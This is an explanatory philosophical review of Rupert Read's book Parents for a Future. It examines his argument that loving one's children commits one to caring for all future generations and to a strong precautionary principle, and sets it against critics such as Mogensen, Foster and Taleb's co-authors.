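# Rupert Read's Parents for a Future and the Ethics of Caring for Future Generations

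## What is Parents for a Future, and what was it written to do?

*Parents for a Future: How Loving Our Children Can Prevent Climate Collapse* (2021) is a short book by Rupert Read, a British philosopher and climate campaigner. Read argues that anyone who loves their own children is thereby committed to caring for every later generation, and for the living world those generations will need. He then asks what this commitment requires of governments and of the reader, and ends by calling for a mass movement of parents.

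Read taught philosophy at the University of East Anglia in Norwich until 2023, and much of his academic work concerns Ludwig Wittgenstein. He sat on Norwich City Council for the Green Party from 2004 to 2011. In 2018 he refused to debate a climate change denier on the BBC, which afterwards stopped using deniers to balance climate scientists. He then became a spokesperson for Extinction Rebellion, the civil disobedience movement whose protests disrupted London in April 2019. He now directs the Climate Majority Project, which tries to bring climate action into the mainstream. Read has no children, and writes that he decided many years ago that this was how he could best care for the future. He names two nieces and a nephew as the young people who keep him thinking about the future.

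### A problem of the will

Scientists have known since the late 1980s that human activity is dangerously heating the climate, yet people have emitted more greenhouse gas since then than in all earlier history. Read starts from this failure, reasoning that if evidence were enough to move people, it would have done so by now. He takes his diagnosis from Wittgenstein, who wrote that the difficulties to overcome are those of the will, not of the intellect. He thinks people want a safe future but don't want to do what it requires, above all drastically cut energy use, so they look for reasons to delay.

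Outright denial of climate science is one such reason, but Read thinks a softer form of denial is far more common, and he admits to slipping into it himself. Soft deniers accept the science but assume that society can cope without serious changes to its economy or way of life. Government inaction reinforces this assumption, because people suppose the authorities would be doing something if things were really so bad. Read also thinks that artists have not made the danger feel real. He cites the novelist Amitav Ghosh, who argued in *The Great Derangement* (2016) that climate breakdown is too strange for the realist novel. Ghosh lived through a freak tornado in Delhi and never found a way to put it into his fiction.

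For a book that gives up on facts as a motive, *Parents for a Future* contains some startling ones. Read opens his second chapter with three numbers:

- Human beings may be driving a species extinct every ten to fifteen minutes.
- The carbon from a litre of petrol eventually traps about sixty thousand times as much heat as the burning petrol gave off.
- The British government's plan for net zero emissions by 2050 allowed thirty more years of making the emergency worse.

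The extinction figure is the least reliable. Read concedes in an endnote that the true rate may be orders of magnitude lower, but he defends the higher figure by arguing that it would be rash to assume the lower one. He uses this reasoning throughout the book and calls it the Precautionary Principle, the rule that people should avoid a risk of serious, irreversible harm even before the evidence for it is conclusive.

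Read settled on family as the motive to appeal to. He told the podcast Accidental Gods, in its 2021 episode *Parents for A Future*, that the core idea had come to him many years earlier. He had noticed how many people say they like birds and green spaces but care most about their own family. Environmentalists usually try to widen such people's affections. Read wondered whether an argument could start from the affections they already had, without requiring them to love nature first.

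Read's diagnosis leaves out part of the difficulty. A parent may feel the danger to her children acutely and still see that nothing she does alone will alter the climate, and companies that profit from fossil fuels will resist her. Read himself lists entrenched fossil interests among the obstacles and says flatly that no individual solution exists. A stronger motive can therefore be only half of his answer, which is why a book about parental love ends with a plan for a political movement.

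### Why an essay, and why the exercises

Read calls the book an essay, though he worries that the form is too slight for its subject, "too redolent of a parlour game". He keeps the word because, in an older sense, to essay something is to try it. He also borrows from the essayist Francis Bacon the idea that an essay tests its reader as well as its writer. A textbook is complete when its author stops writing, but Read says that only what his readers go on to do will complete this book.

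Read also structures the chapters to encourage action. In each of the three main chapters, he begins with a feeling he expects the reader to share, works out what follows from it, and then sets an imaginative exercise meant to turn the conclusion back into a feeling. He calls this pattern "emotion-logic-emotion".

In the chapter 2 exercise, the reader closes her eyes and pictures a child she loves blowing out the candles at a fifth, a fiftieth and a ninety-fifth birthday party. At the last party the child, now old and surrounded by children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren, makes a speech about the reader, who is long dead. The reader then opens her eyes and writes down the speech she would want to have earned. In chapter 3, one person leads a blindfolded partner around open ground, places the partner's hand on bark or soil, and now and then lowers the blindfold and invites them to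 look into "the mirror", meaning whatever is in front of them. In chapter 4, each member of a small group speaks on an issue with long-term consequences, such as nuclear power, first from their own point of view, then as an opponent, then as an animal affected by the decision, and finally as their own great-great-grandchild.

Read learned the last two exercises from the environmental teacher Joanna Macy. He told Accidental Gods that he puts the animal before the descendant because people who have just tried to speak as a wolf may find it easier to speak as a great-great-grandchild. He also said that sceptical participants often find that the distant being starts to seem real. This is a practitioner's impression, and the case for the book's method depends on the separate question of whether the feeling lasts or changes what anyone does.

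### The argument in four steps

Read tries to justify concern for future people by starting from partiality, which means giving more moral weight to those close to you, such as your children, than to strangers. Many other arguments for future people depend on setting partiality aside.

1. **Children.** You love your own children, for their own sake, about as much as you love anything.
2. **All descendants.** Your children will love their children in the same way, and you do not truly love someone if you wreck what they most care about. So you must care equally for your grandchildren, and the same reasoning applies to every generation after them. Over time your descendants will spread and mix until they could be anyone, so care for them becomes care for humanity. This is the iteration argument.
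3. **The living Earth.** Human beings depend on ecosystems that they barely understand. Anyone who puts human beings at the centre of moral concern (anthropocentrism) and looks far enough ahead will therefore act just like someone who puts the whole planetary ecosystem there (ecocentrism).
4. **Institutions and action.** Present politics does not protect the far future. Read therefore proposes citizens' assemblies to plan the way out of the emergency, a permanent panel of Guardians for Future Generations, and a legal framework built on the Precautionary Principle. He also asks the reader to help bring them about.

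Read uses the word "long-termism" for this habit of thinking many generations ahead. That does not make him an adherent of longtermism, the view associated with the philosophers William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

Read presents these steps as a chain of logic, saying that the argument of the earlier chapters "logically entails" a path for which his three reforms are the bare minimum. But the steps rest on different kinds of claims. The second is a claim about what love involves. The third depends on ecology and on how people should act when they know little about it. The fourth adds a political judgement about which institutions would work. A reader could accept everything before it and still prefer, for example, a carbon tax and a stronger parliament. Read partly concedes this when he asks people to fight for these reforms "or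 ideas like them".

### From justice to care

Several parts of the book predate it. The Guardians first appeared in *Guardians of the Future*, a pamphlet Read wrote for Green House, a think tank he co-founded. He launched it in Parliament in January 2012. Other Green House papers show the moral outlook behind the Guardians. *How ought we to think of our relationship to future generations* argues chiefly that we owe other sentient beings, present and future, love and care first of all. On this view, rights and justice fully apply only among potential equals who can make claims against one another, and people who do not yet exist cannot make claims. *How to relate ourselves to future people* describes future people as the most dispossessed of all.

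Read worked the idea out more carefully with Ruth Makoff, also of the University of East Anglia. In *Beyond Just Justice*, Makoff and Read (2016) object that philosophers treat almost every question about future people as a question of justice. They think two pictures of justice lie behind this habit. In distributive justice, someone shares out a stock of goods fairly between groups, so the people of the next century look like the inhabitants of another country. In procedural justice, the parties meet, as if in a court or a negotiation, and agree on fair terms. Both pictures suit people who are alive at the same time. But earlier generations create later ones and the conditions they live in, and later generations can never take part in negotiating the terms.

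Makoff and Read criticise the economist Robert Solow's suggestion that our poorer ancestors were perhaps too generous to us and could fairly have saved less and enjoyed more. They find this morally abhorrent as well as confused, since any society that learns will leave its successors with more than it had. They replace Solow's fair-minded judge with a gardener who has a young rosemary bush. It has five sprigs this year and, if she tends it, will have about twenty next year. If she insists on equal harvests and cuts five now so as to cut five later, the plant will probably die. If she cuts one, she can take five or more next year and the bush will thrive. An economist might answer that she has found the best distribution over time. Makoff and Read accept this description as possible, but they think it draws attention to the size of each harvest rather than the health of the plant, which is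 what matters.

Makoff and Read challenge procedural justice with the example of a baby. A parent who resolved to divide food and warmth "fairly" with an infant would alarm anyone, because the parent alone would decide what counted as fair. Good parents act from love and reorder their own needs around the child's. Makoff and Read follow the philosopher Hans Jonas in treating the relation of parent to newborn as the archetype of responsibility, but Jonas thought the child's need alone was enough to create the duty, while they insist on love as well. They would keep talk of justice between generations, which they think works tolerably well for questions such as who should pay for pensions, but no longer as the main frame.

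The obvious difficulty is that parents love a particular child they know, and nobody can know a person born three centuries from now. Makoff and Read reply that parents who learn that their unborn child is in danger often care for it more, and that the fragility of future people could awaken our care in the same way. But those parents were already attached to the child, and danger may deepen an attachment without being able to create one. The iteration argument, which does not appear in the paper, offers a way to extend attachment to future people through a chain of attachments that starts with a child the reader already loves.

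Roman Krznaric's *The Good Ancestor* (2020), a popular book on long-term thinking, is a more recent influence. Read adapted the birthday exercise from it. He also refers readers to it for the idea that we finally become ancestors and for "cathedral thinking", which means planning projects that their founders will not live to see finished.

### "Your money and/or your life"

In the last chapter Read borrows the highwayman's demand, "your money or your life", and asks readers to give either their working lives or most of their money. He has in mind the money for a foreign holiday, a loft conversion, a second home or an inheritance, not a standing order of £10 a month. He suggests a gift of ten thousand pounds, or whatever the reader can manage, and discloses in a note that he has given about ninety thousand pounds of his own salary to radical green causes. He wants the money to go to movements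 like Extinction Rebellion, whose April 2019 protests cost about a million pounds. He credits those protests with Parliament's declaration of a climate emergency and Britain's net zero law, and thinks conservation charities with far larger budgets have achieved nothing comparable.

Readers who give time instead should expect many evenings in meetings, and some should expect arrest or prison. Read asks less of people already overwhelmed by other duties, who need only support those who act. He also says that none of this will feel like sacrifice once readers have absorbed the argument. That claim is surprising given the risk of prison, and it rests largely on his own experience of activism as joyful.

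### The parents' movement and what came of it

Read closes by proposing a movement of parents, for readers who still do not know what to do. He gives the world's parents the role that Karl Marx gave its workers, that of deciding the future. He imagines them flooding the offices of members of Parliament, striking every Monday (and on Tuesdays too, if Mondays fail), and holding the largest march in history after the Glasgow climate conference of November 2021, which he expected to fail. The movement would stay outside party politics and would be too ordinary for a hostile press to dismiss as it had dismissed Extinction Rebellion. Read says he cannot lead it because he is not a parent, but he offers to advise and considers heading a satellite group called "Aunts and Uncles for a future".

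While finishing the book, Read discovered that an organisation with nearly the same name already existed. Parents For Future had begun as a support group for Fridays For Future, the school strike movement that Greta Thunberg started in 2018, and was growing into an international network. Read welcomed it and hoped to work with it, but he had no part in founding it and was proposing something much larger. The two names were soon confused. The podcast's notes for his interview invite listeners to join "Parents For Future" and then direct them to the accounts for Read's project.

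In *Parents for a future!*, an excerpt adapted for the website Resilience, Read (2021) repeated the call for a movement and gave a web address where readers could get involved. The excerpt keeps the metaphor of parenting the future and the three political reforms but omits nearly all the reasoning that connects them. No parents' strike followed on the scale he had imagined, and the march did not happen either.

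Read's own organising took another direction with the Climate Majority Project, launched in June 2023. It has the breadth he wanted for the parents' movement and avoids partisan causes for the same reason, but it appeals to the public at large and offers a moderate alternative to disruptive protest. After *Why Climate Breakdown Matters* (2022), he co-wrote *Transformative Adaptation* with Morgan Phillips and Manda Scott, who had interviewed him for Accidental Gods. The book is about how communities can change themselves to withstand a degree of climate breakdown that Read now regards as unavoidable. At the end of *Parents for a Future*, he had already hoped that parents would take up this work. If they can no longer keep the disaster away, loving their children must also mean preparing their community to live through it.

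## Does loving your own children commit you to caring for every later generation?

The iteration argument fills the second chapter of *Parents for a Future*, and its premises run as follows:

1. You value your children for their own sake, not as playthings or copies of yourself.
2. If you value people for their own sake, you value what they most deeply value.
3. What your children will most deeply value is their own children. Read infers this from the assumption that children resemble their parents in fundamentals.
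4. So you value your grandchildren as deeply as your children. The same step leads on to great-grandchildren and to every generation after them, "like a mathematical induction".
5. Your descendants will multiply, spread and mix with the rest of humanity. You cannot know where they will live, so caution requires you to assume that they may be anyone, anywhere.

In a proof by induction, a mathematician shows that a statement holds for the first number, and that whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. The statement then holds for every number. Each step must be exact, because a step that is only roughly right may lead to a very wrong conclusion after fifty repetitions. Read's version does not require an infinite future. He accepts that the Sun will one day swallow the Earth, but replies that the value lies in each generation along the way, not in humanity lasting for ever.

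### What loving someone commits you to

The second premise looks false as it stands. Read imagines an eccentric aunt whose nephew loves her but cares little for her enthusiasms, and even wishes she had fewer of them. The philosopher John Foster (2024) makes the same objection in *Philosophy for Coming Through*, a review of Read's next book for the journal *Think*. His elder son once cared a great deal about how Arsenal football club did, but Foster remained indifferent. Foster also asks why he must care most about his children rather than, say, his work.

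Read answers that he means only what people value most deeply. The nephew may ignore his aunt's hobbies, but he would not really be caring for her if he frustrated the "essential life-project" that gave her life its meaning. Raising and protecting children is such a project, and parents share it with their children.

This answers the Arsenal example, but it also changes the premise. The new premise could mean that loving your child requires loving what your child most loves, and just as much, or only that it requires not destroying what your child most loves. The aunt example supports only the second, weaker reading. You can love a friend who loves her husband above all else without loving him as she does, but you could hardly claim to care about her if you ruined him.

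Read uses both readings. He says early in the chapter that valuing your children leads to valuing all your descendants "just as profoundly", which is the strong one. When he answers the objection about the aunt, he says that what matters is giving your grandchildren the opportunity to flourish. By the end of the chapter the task is to ensure "that we do not blot out the far future" and that our children have the chance to care for theirs. His conclusions differ in how much they need:

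| Read's conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| We must not wreck the climate or leave lasting poisons behind. | The weak reading. Doing either would ruin what our children most care about. |
| A loving parent cares equally about every generation. | The strong reading. You can refrain from ruining people's lives and still care about them far less than about your child. |
| Love for your children amounts to care for all future humanity. | The strong reading, together with the claim that descendants mix. |
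| Readers should give their working lives or most of their money. | More than the weak reading, since it asks people to stop harm that others are doing as well as to do none themselves. |

Under the weak reading, our obligation can extend to every later generation without weakening. The economist Richard Howarth showed how in 1992, with what he called a chain of obligation. He argued that if we leave a damaged world we harm our own children, because we compromise their ability to meet their duties to their children while living well themselves. Suppose our actions will ruin the lives of the tenth generation. The ninth will then be unable to do its duty by the tenth, so the eighth cannot leave the ninth able to do its duty, and so on back to our own children. The argument doesn't require anyone to love a distant descendant, only that each generation leave the next able to do what it was itself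 able to do.

Howarth had another reason for passing the duty through our children. They are particular people whom we can wrong, whereas it is not yet settled who will be alive in a hundred years. In *The Chain of Love and Duty*, the philosopher Anca Gheaus likewise asks what we owe our own children when it comes to leaving them a sustainable world.

### Whether care fades

On the strong reading of Read's argument, the fiftieth generation matters to you as much as the first. Suppose you care about each grandchild *w* times as much as about each child, and your concern is multiplied by *w* again with each later generation. A descendant *n* generations after your child then gets *w* to the power *n* times the concern you have for your child. If *w* is 0.9, which seems generous, that is about 35% after ten generations, or roughly three hundred years, and 0.5% after fifty. Even if *w* is 0.99,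 it drops to about 60% after fifty generations. Read's result follows only if *w* is exactly 1.

Read expects some readers to feel that their love must diminish at some later generation, and he asks them to imagine telling their children so. He thinks a child would answer that a love that does not extend to the grandchildren is missing something, and that the same conversation could take place in every later generation. He concludes that if you care less about your grandchildren than about your children, you do not care about your children as much as you claimed.

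The imagined child can fairly complain if her parent is indifferent to her own children, but her complaint is much weaker if the parent loves them only slightly less than she does, and it weakens further with each later generation. Her complaint about the fiftieth generation has force only if she loves that generation as she loves her own children, and whether anyone does, or must, is the point in dispute.

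Treating *w* as constant is also too simple. Read jokes that older readers may be slightly fonder of their grandchildren than of their children, which would put *w* above 1 at that link. But grandparents know their grandchildren. The Green House reviewer, writing for the think tank that Read co-founded, says their love for their son grew out of years of getting up in the night, hours in playgrounds and slow walks, and out of the boy's dependence and love in return. The reviewer accepts intellectually that loving him means caring for those who come after him, but feels nothing nearly as strong for descendants who do not exist.

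*The Motivation Problem, Future Generations, and the Idea of "Leaving the Earth No Worse"* (2019) recounts an argument the philosopher Norman Care made in 1982. Care said that love needs a particular person as its object, but future people are faceless, and we don't know what they will want, hope for or fear. If someone claimed to be moved by love for them, he thought, something else must have aroused the feeling, perhaps a drug. The 2019 paper replies that duty and altruism often fail to move us to help living strangers too, so future people are not a special case. That is true, but it doesn't help Read, who wanted a stronger motive than the one we have for helping strangers.

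Read replies that our love can commit us to more than we feel. He concedes that human beings evolved to pull a child out of the path of a car, not to protect her descendants from its exhaust. He takes this as a reason to press the argument harder, since its logic is unaffected, and he offers the word "care" to anyone who cannot love people who do not yet exist. This is a fair defence of the logic, but it weakens his reason for appealing to parental love, which was to motivate people to act. If parents must reason their way to love for distant descendants, the appeal is another argument addressed to the intellect.

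In an endnote, Read credits the image of a chain of love to *Man's Responsibility for Nature* (1974) by the Australian philosopher John Passmore. William Grey, in *Environmental Values*, reports Passmore's view that our concern for the future rests on love, not justice. Passmore thought that people cannot love their grandchildren's grandchildren, whom they do not know, but that they love their grandchildren and hope those grandchildren will have grandchildren to love in turn. Such a chain can reach any generation even if each person's love extends only two links, because someone is always close enough to love those who come next. But it does not make anyone alive today care equally about every generation. The 2019 paper derives from Passmore's chain the aim of leaving the earth no worse than we found it, which is close to what the weak reading supports.

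Some philosophers go further and hold that it is morally proper to care less about more distant descendants. In his 2019 working paper *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, Andreas Mogensen defends what he calls discounting for kinship. He argues that ordinary morality lets us favour our children strongly and our grandchildren less strongly, with the permitted favour shrinking as the relationship grows more distant. He counts as kinship any family ties that people take to matter, biological or not.

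On Mogensen's account, though, the only part of our care that shrinks is the extra amount on top of the concern we owe everybody, so no descendant should ever count for less than a stranger alive today. He tests this with a discount rate of 1.5% a year, which over five hundred years would cut a descendant's weight to 1/1,710 of our own. Accepting that would mean valuing one of us above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that the weight should never fall below 1/500, leaving aside the chance that humanity dies out first.

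Mogensen also thinks we are required to show some favouritism, though much less than we are permitted to show. A parent who gave her own child no more weight than an unrelated child might deserve criticism. If he is right, someone who cared equally about every generation could fall slightly short as a parent. Makoff and Read had opposed Michael Slote's similar view that we always have stronger obligations to people nearer to us in time. But they claimed only that we should sometimes put future people first, which is easier to defend than equal concern for all.

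Neither Mogensen nor Read gives much of an argument for his starting point. Mogensen takes it as plausible that partiality declines with each generation and works out what follows, while Read says that this common-sense view shows a lack of true love. The example of the friend and her husband suggests that Mogensen is closer to the truth, since love does not usually pass undiminished from one person to another. The dispute may matter less for serious harm. Derek Parfit, whom Mogensen is answering, held that special relationships make no difference to the wrong of inflicting grave harm. Mogensen objects that it would be worse to divert a runaway trolley towards your own child than towards a stranger. He may be right, but it is still unacceptable to ruin a stranger's life for your own convenience, and the weak reading requires only that.

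### When your descendants will be everyone

Read's final premise extends love for one family to care for all of humanity. He points out that people usually have more grandchildren than children, and still more great-grandchildren, and that these descendants will scatter over time. The arithmetic supports him in the long run. If everyone has two children, the number of a person's descendants would double each generation and exceed 8 billion after 33 generations, although lines of descent must start to overlap well before then.

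Mathematicians have worked on the same problem looking backwards. *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?*, by the anthropologist John Hawks, explains a model that the statistician Joseph Chang published in 1999. Chang imagined a population of constant size in which people pair off at random. He proved that in a large population, everyone's most recent common ancestor lived about log₂*N* generations ago, where *N* is the population size. For 8 billion people that is 33 generations, or about a thousand years. Running the model forwards, Hawks says that if the population stays this large, at least one person alive today will be an ancestor of the whole species in a thousand years.

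Read's argument requires that his reader, and not just one person somewhere, become an ancestor of everyone. The relevant date is therefore when everybody now alive has become an ancestor either of everyone then living or of no one. In Chang's model, this takes about 1.77 times as long as it takes for one person to become an ancestor of everyone. For 8 billion people, that is 58 generations, or some 1,700 years.

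Because people do not choose partners at random, Rohde, Olson and Chang (2004), in *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans*, simulated groups that live apart and mostly marry among themselves, with a few people moving between them in each generation. Olson compares the result to a small-world network, in which a few links between clusters make the whole behave almost like one tightly connected group. The separation pushed the most recent common ancestor back in time less than one might expect. *Scientific American* gives the model's dates for that ancestor as no earlier than 1400 BC and possibly as late as AD 55. A few thousand years before that, each person then alive was an ancestor of either everyone living today or no one living today.

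Any given reader may end up with no descendants. If people have two children on average and the number varies at random, about one line in five eventually dies out. Read admits that lines can end but says it would be foolish to count on it. The pace at which family trees mix could also change. Hawks thinks the migrations of the past five hundred years have done more than any others to connect them, which suggests that they may mix faster in the future than they did in the past. However, Read hopes for a world in which people travel less and put down roots, which would slow the mixing.

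The claim that family lines eventually mix is sound over thousands of years, but much of the harm that worries Read will come within the next few centuries. If a person and all her descendants have two children each, she will have at most 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, or about one in eight million people in a population of 8 billion. Caution is a reason for a parent not to rely on any particular country as a refuge for these descendants, but it is not a reason to treat every stranger as one of them.

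A parent who cares only about their own descendants still has reason to protect the climate for everyone, because they can't know where those descendants will live. Even the super-rich, Read says, might buy their families only an extra decade or three in a fortified hideaway in New Zealand. Read also says that caring about your own children means giving the Global South exactly the help it needs, since your descendants may live there. This argument is weaker. Most British parents will have few descendants in Bangladesh over the next two centuries, so love for their own family gives them only a faint reason to pay for its sea walls. They have better reasons to pay, such as Britain's share of past emissions, but these are reasons of justice that apply whether or not someone is a parent.

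Mogensen offers a way to extend parental concern to all future people without waiting for families to mix. He imagines two mothers whose children are drowning beside a stranger. Neither woman can save anybody alone, but together they can save two people. Neither has a special reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they clearly have most reason to save their own two children. In the same way, Mogensen suggests, the people alive today may share a parental concern as a group, and that concern would cover everyone born later because they will all descend from some of us.

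This would suit a book that ends by calling for a movement of parents. But the same reasoning gives the group more reason to care about the next generation than about later ones, a decline that Read denies. Mogensen also leaves open whether a reason that everyone has collectively obliges any individual to act on it.

### Childless readers, smaller families and unknown descendants

Read says he would be content with an argument that worked for the eighty or ninety per cent of people who have children, but he then tries to include the rest. Many childless people already devote themselves to others or to the future, and do not need persuading. Others love nieces, nephews or friends' children, and the argument extends easily to them. He thinks he need say nothing to the tiny group of selfish short-termists who remain.

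Childless descendants are a bigger problem for Read's argument than childless readers. If your only child decides, as Read did, to have no children, then she most deeply values something else, and the chain of care from parent to child stops with her. Read could reply that she will probably care about other people's children, but then the argument depends on a general concern for the young rather than on descent.

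Read also considers a shrinking population, in which every couple has one child and numbers halve with each generation. He argues that each generation would still matter as much as the one before, and that an only grandchild might be even more precious. Again, this holds only if care does not fade. When everyone has two children, your total concern can grow even while your concern for each descendant shrinks. If *w* is 0.9 and the number of your descendants doubles each generation, your total concern rises by a factor of 1.8 per generation. With one child per couple, you have only one descendant in each generation, so your total concern fades as fast as your concern for that person.

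One objection is that distant descendants may be so unlike us that we cannot tell what would help them. They might be cyborgs, live on Mars, or have given up reproduction. Read answers that we need to look only as far ahead as we can foresee a plausible need. Providing for food, water and shelter does no harm if our successors turn out not to need them, but it would be reckless to risk their lives by assuming they won't. This seems right, and it suits the weak reading especially well, because we can avoid poisoning someone's water without knowing their tastes.

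A more practical objection is that each generation should look after the next and leave the rest to its successors. Passmore's chain of love is a similar idea. Read agrees that later people will know more about their own situation than we can, and describes our task as getting out of their way. But some of what we do now, such as producing nuclear waste, will cause harm long after our children are dead, and no later generation can undo that harm by being good parents. To leave our descendants free to care for their own children, we have to look further ahead than our own children's lives.

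The Green House reviewer doubts that most of this argument is necessary. In the reviewer's view, climate change will harm people who are already young enough to give us reason to act, and the living world is worth protecting anyway for its own beauty and diversity. Foster is sympathetic to the iteration argument for a similar reason. He suspects that care weakens as the generations become more distant, but he finds the argument's general structure compelling because it shocks us into seeing that climate breakdown is already damaging the bond between living parents and their children, by leaving parents unable to bring up a child to trust in the future.

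Distant generations affect the decision when their interests differ from those of living children. The reviewer allows that nuclear waste may be such a case, since today's children would get the electricity and the waste might well stay safe throughout their lives. The polar ice may be another. Read thinks we have probably already set its eventual melting in motion, and much of the flooding would come after everyone now alive is dead. A parent who considered only her own child's lifetime could reasonably spend the money on something else.

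## How does love for children become a demand for radical precaution?

Read starts his third chapter with a parent who accepts that she must not ruin the lives of distant descendants, but who values other species only for what they do for human beings. He argues that she should still protect all of them.

### From human beings to the living world

A parent's descendants will need food, clean water and a stable climate, and these depend on other living things in ways that nobody fully understands. Estimates of the number of species range from about two million to ten million, and biologists are only beginning to work out how soil functions. A beetle that looks insignificant may be a keystone species, one whose loss would cause many others to die out. Read concedes that scientists usually cannot prove that a given species is indispensable, but he considers their ignorance the best reason to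 save all of them. Extinction is permanent, so anyone who lets a species die out is betting that nobody will ever need it. Read replies to people who expect technology to replace what nature provides that nobody would risk losing an arm today just because bionic limbs may be common in thirty years.

The philosopher Bryan Norton had already made a similar claim. His convergence hypothesis holds that people who value nature for human purposes will favour much the same policies as people who value it for its own sake, provided they take a broad and long enough view of human interests. Read says in an endnote that he is radicalising this idea. He concludes that anthropocentrism "collapses into" ecocentrism, and that we and our world are one.

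Read's argument supports Norton's claim better than his own. Two people who back the same law for different reasons may disagree about another case. Suppose a town wants to build a hospital on the only hillside where a rare orchid grows. Someone who cares only about human beings might well build it, since the orchid is very unlikely to matter to anyone's survival. Read would answer that "very unlikely" is not good enough, especially when people take the same risk with thousands of species. But going without the hospital also puts people at risk, and the argument from ignorance gives no way to compare the two risks.

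Read's other argument for protecting nature is based on our attraction to it rather than our ignorance about it. The biologist E. O. Wilson proposed that humans are naturally drawn to living things, a tendency he called biophilia. Read cites an experiment in which hospital patients recovered better if they could see a tree from the ward. If Wilson is right, our descendants would lead poorer lives without wild places even if they could survive without them. This is a good reason to keep forests and birds, but a weaker one for protecting soil microbes, since few people love them even though everyone needs them.

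### The Precautionary Principle

As Read teaches it, the Precautionary Principle roughly forbids taking a path that risks serious, irreversible damage if any available alternative avoids that risk. He applies the rule to inaction as well as action, and he would not wait for conclusive evidence, because it may come too late. The best-known version in international law, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is milder because it includes a test of cost, which Read's does not. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing "cost-effective" measures against such damage.

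He also shifts the burden of proof. A company whose pesticide may kill bees has to show that the pesticide is safe, and cannot defend itself by calling for more research. The demand is reasonable here because the company can run the tests and the public can do without the product in the meantime.

Read applies the same rule to disputed science, where it works less well. He warns that if more than a fraction of the methane frozen near the poles escaped, it would probably wipe out most of humanity. In an endnote he allows that a sudden release may be extremely unlikely, but he thinks only very high confidence would justify dismissing it. Nobody can rule out every imaginable catastrophe with that much confidence, so people still need some idea of which dangers are plausible.

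Read's best example is wearing masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Some scientists wanted proof that masks worked before recommending them. Read thought this was a schoolboy error, since a mask costs little and there is only one chance to stop a pandemic before it spreads. But an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits would also recommend a precaution this cheap, so the precautionary principle makes a difference only when caution requires a large sacrifice.

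Read also relies on precaution twice before he recommends the principle in chapter 4. His iteration argument reaches all of humanity only because it would be incautious to assume that your descendants will live in any particular place. His step from human beings to ecosystems depends on caution as well.

This would be circular if he were trying to prove the principle from parental love. A fairer reading is that the early chapters use a rule careful parents already follow, and chapter 4 asks governments to adopt it. Even so, love does not supply the rule, since loving parents let their children cycle to school, accepting a tiny risk of death for the sake of exercise and independence. A parent who thinks this way may care deeply about her descendants and still ask how likely they are to need a particular beetle. Read calls carefulness an expression of love, and points out that the principle's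 original German name, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, literally means "fore-care principle". But he needs a separate reason for refusing some risks however small, and he had co-written one seven years earlier.

### Ruin and repeated risks

That reason appears in a 2014 paper Read wrote with Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, and three other researchers. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* distinguishes ordinary harm from ruin. A gambler who loses half his money can win it back, but one who loses everything can't keep playing. Similarly, a society can recover and learn from a bad harvest, but not from extinction.

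Small risks of ruin add up if people keep taking them. If each risk is independent and has probability *p*, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Someone who takes a 0.1% risk of ruin once has a 99.9% chance of surviving. After 1,000 times, the chance is about 37%, and after 5,000 it is below 1%. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

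That conclusion is too strong. Survival becomes hopeless only if a society keeps taking risks and those risks do not shrink fast enough. If a society runs a 0.1% risk once and then halves the risk each time, its total risk never reaches 0.2%, however long it continues. Taleb and colleagues would say that any argument that justifies the first gamble will also justify the next. That is a good reason to limit the total risk a society takes, but it does not show that a single small risk is always unacceptable.

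Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because it lasts for ever. Any chance of an infinite loss, however small, would outweigh every finite benefit, so they think cost-benefit analysis breaks down. But Read himself accepts that the Sun will one day end life on Earth, which makes the loss of humanity's future enormous but finite. Infinite losses would also make a one-in-a-million chance of ruin as bad as a one-in-two chance, leaving no way to choose when every option carries some risk. The sensible response is to make ruin as unlikely as possible, but that requires the probability estimates they had hoped to avoid.

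They do restrict the principle to a narrow class of dangers. The harm must be able to spread through a whole system, and the risk must have what statisticians call fat tails, meaning that one extreme event can outweigh all the others put together. Human weight has thin tails, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. Wealth has fat tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion. Scale matters too. A ten-metre fall injures you far more than ten times as badly as a one-metre fall, and likewise a little pollution may do no lasting damage where a great deal would be disastrous. These are some of the verdicts that Taleb and colleagues reach:

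| Case | Does the principle apply? | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified crops | Yes | The plants can spread and cross-breed beyond recall, and farmers grow single varieties over vast areas. |
| Nuclear power in small amounts | No | Accidents do local harm, and researchers have studied the risks extensively. |
| Nuclear power in large amounts | Yes | An unforeseen danger could then become global. |
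| Vaccination | No | It poses no risk to the whole system. |
| Crossing the road | No | One pedestrian's death does not cause anyone else's. |

Parrott Lab, a plant science group at the University of Georgia, scornfully replied that the verdict on genetically modified crops ignored "biological realities and constraints". Taleb and colleagues had anticipated the complaint, arguing that an expert on risk need not be a biologist, just as nobody asks an expert on roulette odds whether he is a carpenter. The comparison fails because a roulette wheel's odds are plain from its design, but it takes knowledge of plants to judge whether a modified gene could spread far enough to ruin the world's food supply. The mathematics of ruin applies only if it could.

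### Nuclear power as a test

Read uses nuclear waste as an example of a harm that outlasts our children. A reactor built today would give their distant descendants "no power — only poison". He compares the waste to an arrow shot towards a distant crowd, an image he takes from his former teacher Derek Parfit. The archer is not innocent just because he doesn't know whom the arrow will hit.

Read's more unusual argument is that building more reactors is utterly reckless because we cannot be sure of keeping civilisation going. People must tend the ponds that cool spent fuel, and he fears that if society broke down, the ponds would boil dry and the fuel would burn, spreading poison across the globe. The danger is real for recently used fuel. But operators can move fuel that has spent several years in a pond into dry casks, which air cools without pumps or power, and Finland has built a repository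 for its waste more than 400 metres underground. Read's fear is therefore a stronger argument for moving old fuel out of the ponds than for building no more reactors.

Read's position on nuclear power also seems to conflict with a 2014 paper he co-wrote with Taleb and others. They thought a government could decide about small amounts of nuclear power by weighing costs and benefits, although they worried about waste that stays toxic for hundreds of thousands of years. (Taleb disclosed that an American nuclear industry association had paid him for a lecture in 2011.) The two positions are compatible if collapse is likely, because reactors that would normally fail one at a time could then all fail together, turning many local dangers into a global one.

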